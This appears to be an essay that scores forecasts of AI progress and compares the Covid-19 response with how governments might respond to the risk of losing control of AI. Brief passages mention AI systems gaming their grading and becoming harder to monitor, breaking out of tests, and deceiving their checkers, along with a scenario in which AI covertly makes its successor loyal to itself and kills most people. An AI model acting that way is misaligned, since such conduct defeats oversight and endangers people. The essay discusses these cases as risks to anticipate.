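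### The 2022 tournament

An older set of forecasts allows a cleaner comparison between generalists and specialists. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people many short-term questions as well as questions about long-term risks to humanity. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall.

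Superforecasters were less accurate than the experts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, superforecasters had given the AI advances that did occur an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Someone who gave 9.7% for each of those advances would have a Brier score of 0.82, where lower is better. Giving 24.6% each time would score 0.57, and giving 50% would score 0.25.

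But these averages favour anyone who expects a lot to happen. A person who gave every advance a 90% chance would have easily beaten both groups, and the figures wouldn't show how many of her predictions failed. The averages are good evidence that superforecasters expected AI to advance too slowly, but weaker evidence that specialists have better judgement.

### Time horizons and freelance jobs

The measure that forecasters of AI argue about most is the time horizon, which comes from METR, the independent organisation that Joe Benton was joining. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

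*P* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^β must be a quarter. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. Most of the forecasters Todd looked at expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April.

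METR found in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. It has since grown faster. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, so a forecaster who used the right method with the old doubling time would be too low by a factor of about six. Even people who follow the subject for a living have had trouble keeping up. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* acknowledges that its mid-January forecast of the year's time horizon already looked too low by early March.

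A long time horizon on software tasks doesn't translate directly into useful work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Paid work is a more direct test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, which is about four doublings in 13 months. An article from late 2025 saying that AI agents fail at 39 out of 40 freelance projects was correct, but a manager who relied on it a year later would be badly misinformed.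 Even being one model behind matters, since Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### "AI 2027", item by item

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most famous AI forecast of the period, is a story that describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and his co-author Scott Alexander wrote about the failures of February 2020. In one of the story's two endings, companies slow down; in the other, they race on, and in 2030 AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. When they published it in April 2025, the five authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI as capable as people, but they put even odds on a somewhat later date.

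| What the scenario describes | What had happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Numerical measures of AI progress in 2025 | Rose at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% on later data |
| Other developments in 2025 | Mostly on schedule |
| Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| AI speeds up AI research | About five months ahead of schedule, if METR's estimates are right |
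| Mid-2027: AI does a week of research overnight | Not due |
| Autumn 2027: AI secretly makes its successor loyal to itself | Not due |
| 2030: AI kills most people, in one ending | Not due |

The first two results come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work, though not especially generously. They compared how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move. Counting each prediction separately gives a higher average of 75%, but they thought grouping similar predictions together was a better guide.

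At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months of progress the scenario predicted between publication and January 2027 would take 32 months (21/0.65), ending in December 2027. The events predicted for December 2027 would move to the middle of 2029. Leaving aside AI's help with research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected even that to be too early, because companies can't keep adding computing power and staff as fast as they have been.

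The authors' forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029, which is a harder test than replacing its programmers. In November METR published its findings from inside Anthropic.

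### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest figures.

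METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The last column applies that guess to each estimate. For the first row, this gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

| How METR measured progress | Pace compared with before | Pace from AI's help alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index of capabilities | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 times |
| Other ways of analysing the same tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 1.1 to 2.5 times |
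| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

METR could not say why including other companies' models lowers the estimate so much. Earlier Anthropic models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

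Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the removed evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way.

Still, the findings changed the "AI 2027" team's forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compared the 1.7 figure with the team's scenario, in which AI did not speed up research that much until five months later. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now all think that AI able to replace a company's researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar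 work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

They support this with several extrapolations, most of which point to dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. Most of the methods extend the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true figure is 1.3 rather than 1.7, the lead over the scenario shrinks or disappears. Even so, the group that many critics thought wildly aggressive had predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025 and then, on METR's figures, slower progress than occurred in 2026.

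### The two camps

The day after that update, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman asked readers of *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) to choose between two groups of experts. He says one group says reasonable things and has been wrong for over a decade, while the other says things that sound insane and has been right. His main example of the first group is Ed Zitron, a technology writer who calls AI a bubble, and his example of the second is Kokotajlo.

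In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the engineer Dan Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts it linked to and checked what had happened. By Bregman's count, Luu scored 26 predictions and found all but one of them wrong. Zitron wrote in 2025 that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired, but Gemini later reached 750 million. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025.

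Luu dropped predictions that could hardly fail, such as one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. That prediction came true, so leaving it out may look unfair to Zitron, but Luu was right to do it because safe predictions can hide a bad record. If Zitron had been 99% sure of all 26 predictions, his average Brier score would be 0.94, which is terrible. Adding 74 safe predictions would improve the average to 0.25 without his knowing anything more about AI.

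Luu is a fairly credible judge. He says he has no particular financial interest in AI companies beyond index funds and some early-stage investments that include relatively little AI. He has also criticised METR's time horizon as not meaningful, and he warns that his article almost certainly contains errors. But he is openly scornful of Zitron, and nobody else has repeated the scoring. Many of the 25 misses also follow from one belief, that language models had stopped improving, so they are not independent mistakes.

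Zitron's record is very poor, but that doesn't mean his camp's is, because Bregman chose who would represent each side. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted extremely fast progress for decades, would represent the other side equally well. *Futurist predictions* (Luu, 2022) found that 7% of Kurzweil's forecasts were accurate, although admirers claim 86% for the same set. Bregman says the successful forecasters won by assuming that exponential trends would continue, but Kurzweil assumed that too. Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, did a little better. Clearer Thinking, a site about reasoning, checked 43 of his dated predictions on various subjects and found that about 16% came true on time.

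Bregman could have chosen the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to represent the sceptics. They don't call AI a hoax, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to change the economy greatly but slowly, as electricity did, because companies and institutions take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Zitron's failed predictions are not evidence against that view.

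Kokotajlo's record supports trusting him about capabilities. In 2021, when he had no job in the industry, he wrote an essay correctly predicting that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. He has since reviewed the whole essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. But we know about the essay because it turned out well, so it is a selected example.

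Bregman also overstates his evidence when he writes that the world is running five months ahead of this group's "scariest predictions". The five-month lead applies only to how much AI speeds up AI research. The scary parts of the scenario are set in 2027 and later.

### Radiologists and the economy

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known AI forecast that predicted change too soon. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read medical scans better than radiologists could. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Bolt (2026) reported in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, on the conservative site Townhall, that Hinton has admitted he was wrong about radiologists' jobs.

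Hinton had combined a claim about AI's ability with a claim about radiologists' employment. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and take legal responsibility for mistakes. Hospitals may also order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. A student who took Hinton's advice would have given up a good career even if he had been exactly right about the software.

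The same distinction explains why AI can exceed nearly every forecast while daily life changes little. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. The companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, but $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of the world's output. Someone who expected slow AI progress and few lost jobs was right about jobs, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

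### Does accuracy about capabilities earn trust about danger?

| Who | Direction of error | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the public | Much too slow about capabilities | Superforecasters matched experts across all subjects in the 2022 tournament |
| AI specialists | Too slow | 2025 survey medians were close on several tests |
| Company leaders | Slightly too fast | – |
| Authors of "AI 2027" | Too fast about 2025, too slow about AI-driven research in 2026 | Most non-numerical predictions for 2025 were on schedule |
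| Zitron | Far too slow | One prediction in 26 |
| Kurzweil, Musk, Hinton on radiologists | Too fast | AI did get good at reading scans |

In September 2026, after the resignations and warnings at Anthropic, the philosopher Carissa Véliz told worried readers to ask who was making a prediction, what data it came from and who would benefit if people believed it. She added in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) that people's record of predicting disruptive technology is abysmal. Her questions are good ones, but the recent record is no reason to worry less, because most of the errors about AI's abilities since 2022 have been underestimates.

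METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. In November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already passed a higher threshold in its safety policy, which is for AI making progress twice as fast. Thresholds like these show how fast capabilities are growing, but they don't show whether anyone has lost control of them.

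Forecasts of AI's dangers differ far more than forecasts of its test scores. In a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 11 experts who were concerned about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. A similar number of sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

An invented example shows how much a good record of forecasting AI capabilities can narrow disagreement about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will surpass the best human experts by 2030, and a 1% chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe, so her overall estimate is 0.1%. If the past two years persuade her to raise the 10% to 60%, her overall estimate rises to 0.6%. Someone who agrees with her about the 60% but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe arrives at 20%. Their remaining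 disagreement is entirely about whether people could keep control of the AI, which FrontierMath scores cannot settle.

So Kokotajlo and others who foresaw the pace of progress deserve attention when they forecast dates, but they haven't earned the same trust about what very capable AI would do. A sceptic who was badly wrong about dates should be more worried than before. Scoring the catastrophe forecasts won't help in time. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the 20% forecast will score 0.04, which is excellent for a single question, and the 0.12% forecast will score almost zero. Forecasts about smaller, earlier events, such as whether models escape from tests or deceive the people checking them, would reveal more. The Forecasting Research Institute had its participants look for the questions whose answers would change their minds most, and it chose only questions that will have answers by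 2030.

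## How far the comparison with AI holds, and what it predicts

No AI catastrophe has happened, so people who want to know how governments would handle one often look at how governments handled Covid-19. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made a careful comparison a few months into the pandemic. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer made a much looser one, which tens of millions of people saw.

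### Krakovna's three parallels

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the transition from useful AI to AI that transforms the world. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) uses Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast. The world economy usually grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, and doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year.

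A slow takeoff seems safer than a sudden one because people have time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that governments had the same three chances in the pandemic and that most wasted them.

Countries had already dealt with SARS, but what they learned did not fit a virus that people could spread before they felt ill. Advanced AI might likewise behave differently from the systems people had learned to manage. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on masks or build testing capacity. Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for AI, because the precautions were cheap and a pandemic is much easier to picture than an AI disaster. People were still calling the virus overblown in March, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was a consensus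 and risk looking hysterical, while those who dismissed the danger looked prudent.

Rohin Shah, who summarised her post in a newsletter about AI alignment, agreed that the response had been poor but doubted that we could learn much about AI from it. He argued that the pandemic had created new problems, such as a worldwide shortage of masks, whereas the causes of AI misbehaviour would change little as systems became more powerful. Krakovna replied that anyone preparing for a respiratory pandemic could have predicted the mask shortage. When another reader pressed him, Shah conceded that governments had also failed at problems they already understood.

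Events since then partly support both. Models already game their grading, the fault Christiano fears in stronger ones, so researchers can study it now. But the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models are harder to monitor. A method that detects the fault in a weak model may therefore miss it in a strong one, much as fever checks missed many people with Covid-19.

Shah also pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for the virus, but he expected governments to have several years to respond to AI. Three and a half years have now passed since the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction, and Congress still has not given the government power to block a dangerous model.

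Shah's best reply was that people can choose not to build a dangerous AI system, while nobody chooses to have a pandemic. Krakovna answered that people can prevent some pandemics too, by limiting contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed, but said people could not prevent all of them. His point is sound, but it helps only if everyone able to build such a system decides not to. Joe Benton says the AI companies don't think they can risk stopping alone.

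Another reader thought a pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, because in a slow one people would plainly see AI improving for years. Krakovna partly agreed, saying that the response in early 2020 was a better guide to an AI takeoff lasting months, and the lack of preparation before 2020 was a better guide to a slow one. But she doubted that useful AI would convince people that something far more powerful was coming. Someone with a robot at home might decide that AI was harmless because the robot had never tried to take over the world.

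In a later comment, Krakovna gave evidence for and against the idea that institutions improve with practice. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas. Canada and Britain banned travel over the Omicron variant when it was already spreading in both countries. But she believed that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope.

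### The reaction that pessimists missed

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an essay posted on LessWrong in June 2020, draws a more hopeful lesson ("X-risks" are existential risks, such as human extinction). Its author had expected governments to respond slowly and incoherently, and they did. But he was surprised by how strongly governments and the public eventually reacted. On 1 March, one LessWrong user had predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected.

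Whether a late reaction is enough depends on how fast the danger grows. European lockdowns brought the reproduction number down from 3 or more to about 0.7, a cut of at least 77%. The same cut would have brought a virus with a reproduction number of 2 down to about 0.5, and it would have faded quickly, but a virus that started at 8 would still have been at about 1.9, and cases would have kept growing.

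The essay describes a hypothetical AI takeoff that follows the same pattern. People ignore years of warnings and several small disasters, then suddenly panic and ban AI development, either just in time or just too late.

One reader doubted this would happen, because people who stayed at home in March 2020 were also protecting themselves, while a company that pauses alone gets no such protection. Another reader warned that even a strict ban might not last long, since researchers keep finding better algorithms.

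### Shumer's essay and its critics

Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes AI writing software. He posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X on 10 February 2026. In *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), he told an interviewer that he had written it for his parents, with AI's help, after trying a new coding model from OpenAI. The post had 73 million views within two days. Fussman put the figure at more than 80 million the following week, in a podcast episode also called *Something Big Is Happening*.

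In *Something big is happening in AI*, the shorter version that Fortune published, Shumer (2026) asks readers to recall February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. Three weeks later, he writes, the whole world had changed. He thinks we are now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

Shumer's main evidence is his own experience at work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work that is better than he could have done. He expects lawyers, accountants, doctors and most other people who work at a screen to have the same experience within one to five years. He cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in that time. By the end of 2026, Shumer writes, AI could already be capable of "massive disruption", although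 the effects would take longer to spread through the economy.

He advises readers to pay $20 a month for a good model, practise with it for an hour a day, save money and be careful about new debt. These are modest steps, and by the cost-loss rule most are worth taking even if he is probably wrong.

John Coogan, who presents a daily technology show, replied the next day. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objected that infections follow a logistic curve, which flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. That is true, but it does not help in February. If *x* people out of a possible *K* have caught the virus, a logistic curve grows at the rate

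*r* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

where *r* is the rate at the very start. When 1% of people have caught it, growth is only 1% slower than on a pure exponential curve. For AI, nobody knows what *K* is or whether it exists, and Coogan himself thinks there is room for enormous growth.

His other objections are better. He expects AI to change society in a series of steps, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust. He also points out that anyone could catch Covid, while AI that writes software affects some jobs far more than others. Patients still want a human surgeon to operate on them, for example. One of his readers called AI a "reverse COVID", because people who work with their hands and face to face have the least to fear from it.

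Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) objected to the comparison mainly because it frightens people. In their reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, which Fortune also published, they argue that AI gives ordinary people abilities they never had, and cite a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's fatal illness and get him the care he needed. They fear that gloomy essays push legislators to restrict AI. Both are affiliated with the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, so people who offer reassurance can have an interest in this debate too. Their examples show that AI is useful, which Shumer also believes, but not that it will leave most office jobs intact.

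Other critics attacked Shumer's evidence. A column in TribLive called the essay "more testimony than evidence", because it cited no data in its 4,783 words showing that millions of office workers would soon lose their jobs. According to Velikov, in *Something Big Is Happening*, the longer original did cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. But in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that Shumer did not mention METR's standard for success, which requires a model to succeed only half the time, and only at coding tasks. Marcus adds that Shumer once made exaggerated claims about a model of his own, and that other people could not reproduce them.

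Weeks makes the best case against Shumer's timing in *Fact checking AI claims*. Covid forced the whole world to respond at once, whereas companies adopt AI at the slow pace of large organisations. The bank Morgan Stanley took two years to move an AI assistant from pilot to full use. In a survey of chief executives that Weeks cites, 56% of companies investing in AI reported no return.

### Ten months later

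| Who | Claim in February 2026 | How it looked in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Shumer | AI capable of "massive disruption" could exist by the end of the year | AI improved faster than most people forecast, but he never defined the phrase |
| Shumer, citing Amodei | Half of entry-level office jobs go within one to five years | Little sign of it in total employment, and years left to run |
| Coogan | There will be bottlenecks and time to adjust | Right so far |
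| Chilson and Frazier | Fear puts pressure on legislators to restrict AI | Three major federal bills, none of them law |

The record on capabilities supports Shumer. In August, Ajeya Cotra scored her January forecasts in Planned Obsolescence and estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure that one could manage a child's birthday party.

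The record on jobs favours Shumer's critics. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000, according to *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026). But government jobs fell by 12,000 while private employers added 6,000, so the overall loss is weak evidence that what Shumer described has begun. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) also reports that investment in AI helped factories add workers. Unemployment fell to 4.0% partly because people had stopped looking for work. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, and we can't tell from these figures how many of those people left because of AI.

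Young graduates have done worse. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, found no "jobs apocalypse" but put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and thought AI might be part of the reason. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports that young graduates used to be less likely than the average worker to be unemployed and are now about a third more likely. Personnel managers told researchers that AI leads companies to cut back on hiring more than to fire people, which makes its effect hard to measure.

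Some of the people Shumer relied on have become more cautious. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Amodei had stopped giving specific numbers for job losses. OpenAI's Sam Altman had accused companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Finance chiefs expected AI to eliminate about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or 0.4% of the total.

Shumer was right that many people underestimated AI, but his comparison with February 2020 suggested that they would find out within weeks. Ten months after his essay, most people's working lives had changed little, whereas Covid had killed about 1.8 million people by the same point after February 2020.

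### Comparing the two dangers

Shumer wrote mainly about jobs, but the table compares Covid-19 in February 2020 with the danger that people lose control of very capable AI, which is what worries Krakovna and Christiano.

| Feature | Covid-19, February 2020 | AI, December 2026 | Effect on the case for acting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is growing | Infections, which do harm directly | Test scores and task lengths, which do not | Weakens it |
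| Mechanism and past cases | Well understood, with several past pandemics | Disputed, with no past case | Makes both alarm and calm less certain |
| Visible harm | Full hospitals in Wuhan, then in Lombardy | Hacking by AI agents, but no mass deaths | Weakens it, and makes action less likely |
| Warners' interests | Few had anything to sell | Many work for AI companies or used to | Weakens their word, but not evidence that outsiders can check |
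| Who can act | Every government and household | A few companies and governments | Mixed: fewer have to agree, but acting alone costs more |
| Whether waiting brings information | Yes, if somebody is testing | Yes, but companies hold much of the evidence | Strengthens the case for outside testing |
| Cost of a false alarm | Lost schooling and income, or spare masks | Delayed benefits and new government powers | Depends on the measure |
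| Reversibility | Nobody could undo the deaths, but the emergency ended | Loss of control might be permanent | Strengthens it |

In February 2020 officials could estimate deaths by multiplying infections by a death rate, but there is no such calculation for AI. Neither an estimate of 20% for the chance of catastrophe nor one of 0.12% follows from an accepted theory. This is a reason for less confidence on both sides, and for giving more weight to direct evidence, such as whether models escape from tests.

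The people who warn about AI also have more power over the danger than those who warned about Covid. Carter Mecher could send emails about the virus but could not slow it down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the company's chief executive signed July's statement on pacing AI. Leaders like him could slow their own companies' work tomorrow, though their rivals might not follow. Ordinary households, however, have less power than they had in 2020, when they could buy masks and stay at home. Shumer's advice may protect someone's career, but households cannot prepare for a loss of control of AI.

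The best reason to act earlier than the visible harm would justify is that an unnecessary pause is easier to undo than a takeover by AI. But AI that arrives later also cures diseases later. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* takes the opposite lesson from Covid and warns that fear of AI will concentrate authority in institutions that are slow to admit mistakes. People who think governments kept some Covid restrictions too long have a fair point. That point is a good argument for making emergency powers expire unless legislators renew them, but a weaker one against testing models, because testing restricts nobody.

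### Measuring delay in doublings

A three-week delay over a virus and a year's delay over AI are hard to compare in days. But if a quantity doubles every *D* days, a delay of *L* days multiplies it by

2^(*L*/*D*)

In March 2020, Boris Johnson chaired his first emergency meeting on the virus three weeks before Britain locked down. Arnold and colleagues estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut England's confirmed cases by 74%, and two weeks earlier by 93%. Both figures imply that cases doubled about every 3.6 days, or about 5.8 times in those three weeks.

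In Germany the virus spread faster still. According to *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, each infected person initially infected 0.41 others a day, while 12% of infected people recovered or otherwise stopped spreading the virus each day. The difference, 0.29, gives a doubling time of ln 2/0.29, or 2.4 days.

| What grows | Doubling time | Delay | Doublings | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
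| Infections, England | 3.6 days | 3 weeks | 5.8 | 57 |
| Infections, Germany | 2.4 days | 3 weeks | 8.8 | about 430 |
| AI time horizon, at the pace METR reported in March 2025 | 7 months | 1 year | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| AI time horizon, at the fastest pace estimated in April 2026 | 4 months | 1 year | 3 | 8 |

Delays in the pandemic did less damage than the formula implies, because people became more careful before governments made them. Under the formula, locking down England a week later would have multiplied infections by 3.8. Knock and colleagues, whose model has its own problems, estimated that it would have multiplied deaths by 2.7. They estimated that deaths would have risen most where the epidemic had started more recently, with an increase of 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, compared with 117% in London, which the virus had reached early.

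Voluntary caution can prevent many deaths if it starts early. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimates that Spain, which had 23,467 deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic, would have had 3,487 if it had closed down two weeks earlier. The paper estimates 11,430 deaths if people had changed their own behaviour two weeks earlier, with no closures.

At the faster pace, AI's time horizon doubles as many times in a year as England's epidemic did in 11 days in March 2020. By this measure, legislators have much more time than ministers had then, but they also work more slowly. The time horizon would double 4.5 times, growing 23-fold, in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect.

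When infections double, deaths roughly double a few weeks later, or more than double if hospitals are full. But a doubled time horizon does not mean doubled danger, because a time horizon measures only ability. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers who developed the measure, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. A model with twice that horizon can do longer programming tasks, but the horizon doesn't measure whether the model would deceive anyone or whether its safeguards work.

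Suppose the horizon rises from 12 hours to 96 in a year. If danger were proportional to the horizon, it would grow eightfold. If each doubling added the same amount of danger, the year would add three times that amount. Or there might be almost no danger until AI could do some particular 80-hour job, such as breaking into outside computers and hiding there. In that case, danger would barely change for 11 months and then rise sharply in the twelfth. Nobody knows which of these is closest. Legislators can still learn from the formula that a law they write for today's models will apply to much more capable ones.

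### Five predictions

If people respond to AI much as they responded to Covid-19, these predictions should hold until the end of 2027.

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Governments act on harm close to home more than on a steep trend | Congress limits the training of advanced AI before an AI incident has seriously hurt Americans |
| How many people a warning reaches depends little on the warner's record | The most widely read AI warnings of 2027 come mostly from people with good scored forecasts |
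| Organisations that have had an accident tighten their rules first | Leading AI companies without one adopt equally strict rules just as early |
| After a disaster, governments do more than most experts had thought possible | AI causes 1,000 deaths in a rich democracy, and three months later its government has imposed no new restrictions |
| Governments put off cheap preparation as well as expensive restrictions | The United States makes outside testing of advanced models compulsory while leaving their development unrestricted |

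There is good evidence that local harm matters. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) found that Americans began to avoid shops and other businesses before any legal order required it, and that how much they did so depended closely on the number of Covid deaths in their county. Everyone could see the same national trend, so the trend alone can't explain the differences between counties. With AI, candidates in November talked more about jobs and electricity bills than about extinction, and the three federal bills followed a summer of hacking incidents. There are exceptions. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what it could do in tests, before anyone had used it in an attack, and California passed its law protecting AI whistleblowers in 2025.

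Shumer's warning is the clearest case of one that spread even though the person giving it did not have a good record. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic drew far less attention that month. In 2020, Eric Feigl-Ding's alarmed tweets got attention although the number in them was out of date, while Mecher's better-informed emails reached only a small circle. This evidence is weak because these are a few famous cases and Mecher was not trying to reach the public.

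Taiwan and South Korea are the best evidence that a bad experience makes institutions act sooner, and the faster response to Omicron is consistent with this. Canada shows that the effect can fade. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests after their models broke out. But they build some of the most capable models and had more reason than most companies to be careful, so their response is only weak evidence of the same effect in AI.

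In March 2020, European governments ordered lockdowns that their advisers had recently thought impossible. No AI incident has been bad enough to test whether a disaster would produce a similarly strong reaction. An article by Oxford's Saïd Business School argues that people who face exponential change tend to act too late and then overreact. If that happens with AI, the first strict laws may be badly designed because legislators will write them in a hurry.

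Most governments failed to make cheap preparations for Covid-19 in February 2020. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* recommends learning from this and paying for monitoring and stress tests of AI now, before the first visible disaster. The United States still has no law requiring outside tests of advanced models. Britain is evidence against the prediction that governments will fail to prepare early for AI, because it set up the body that is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, when the danger was mostly hypothetical.
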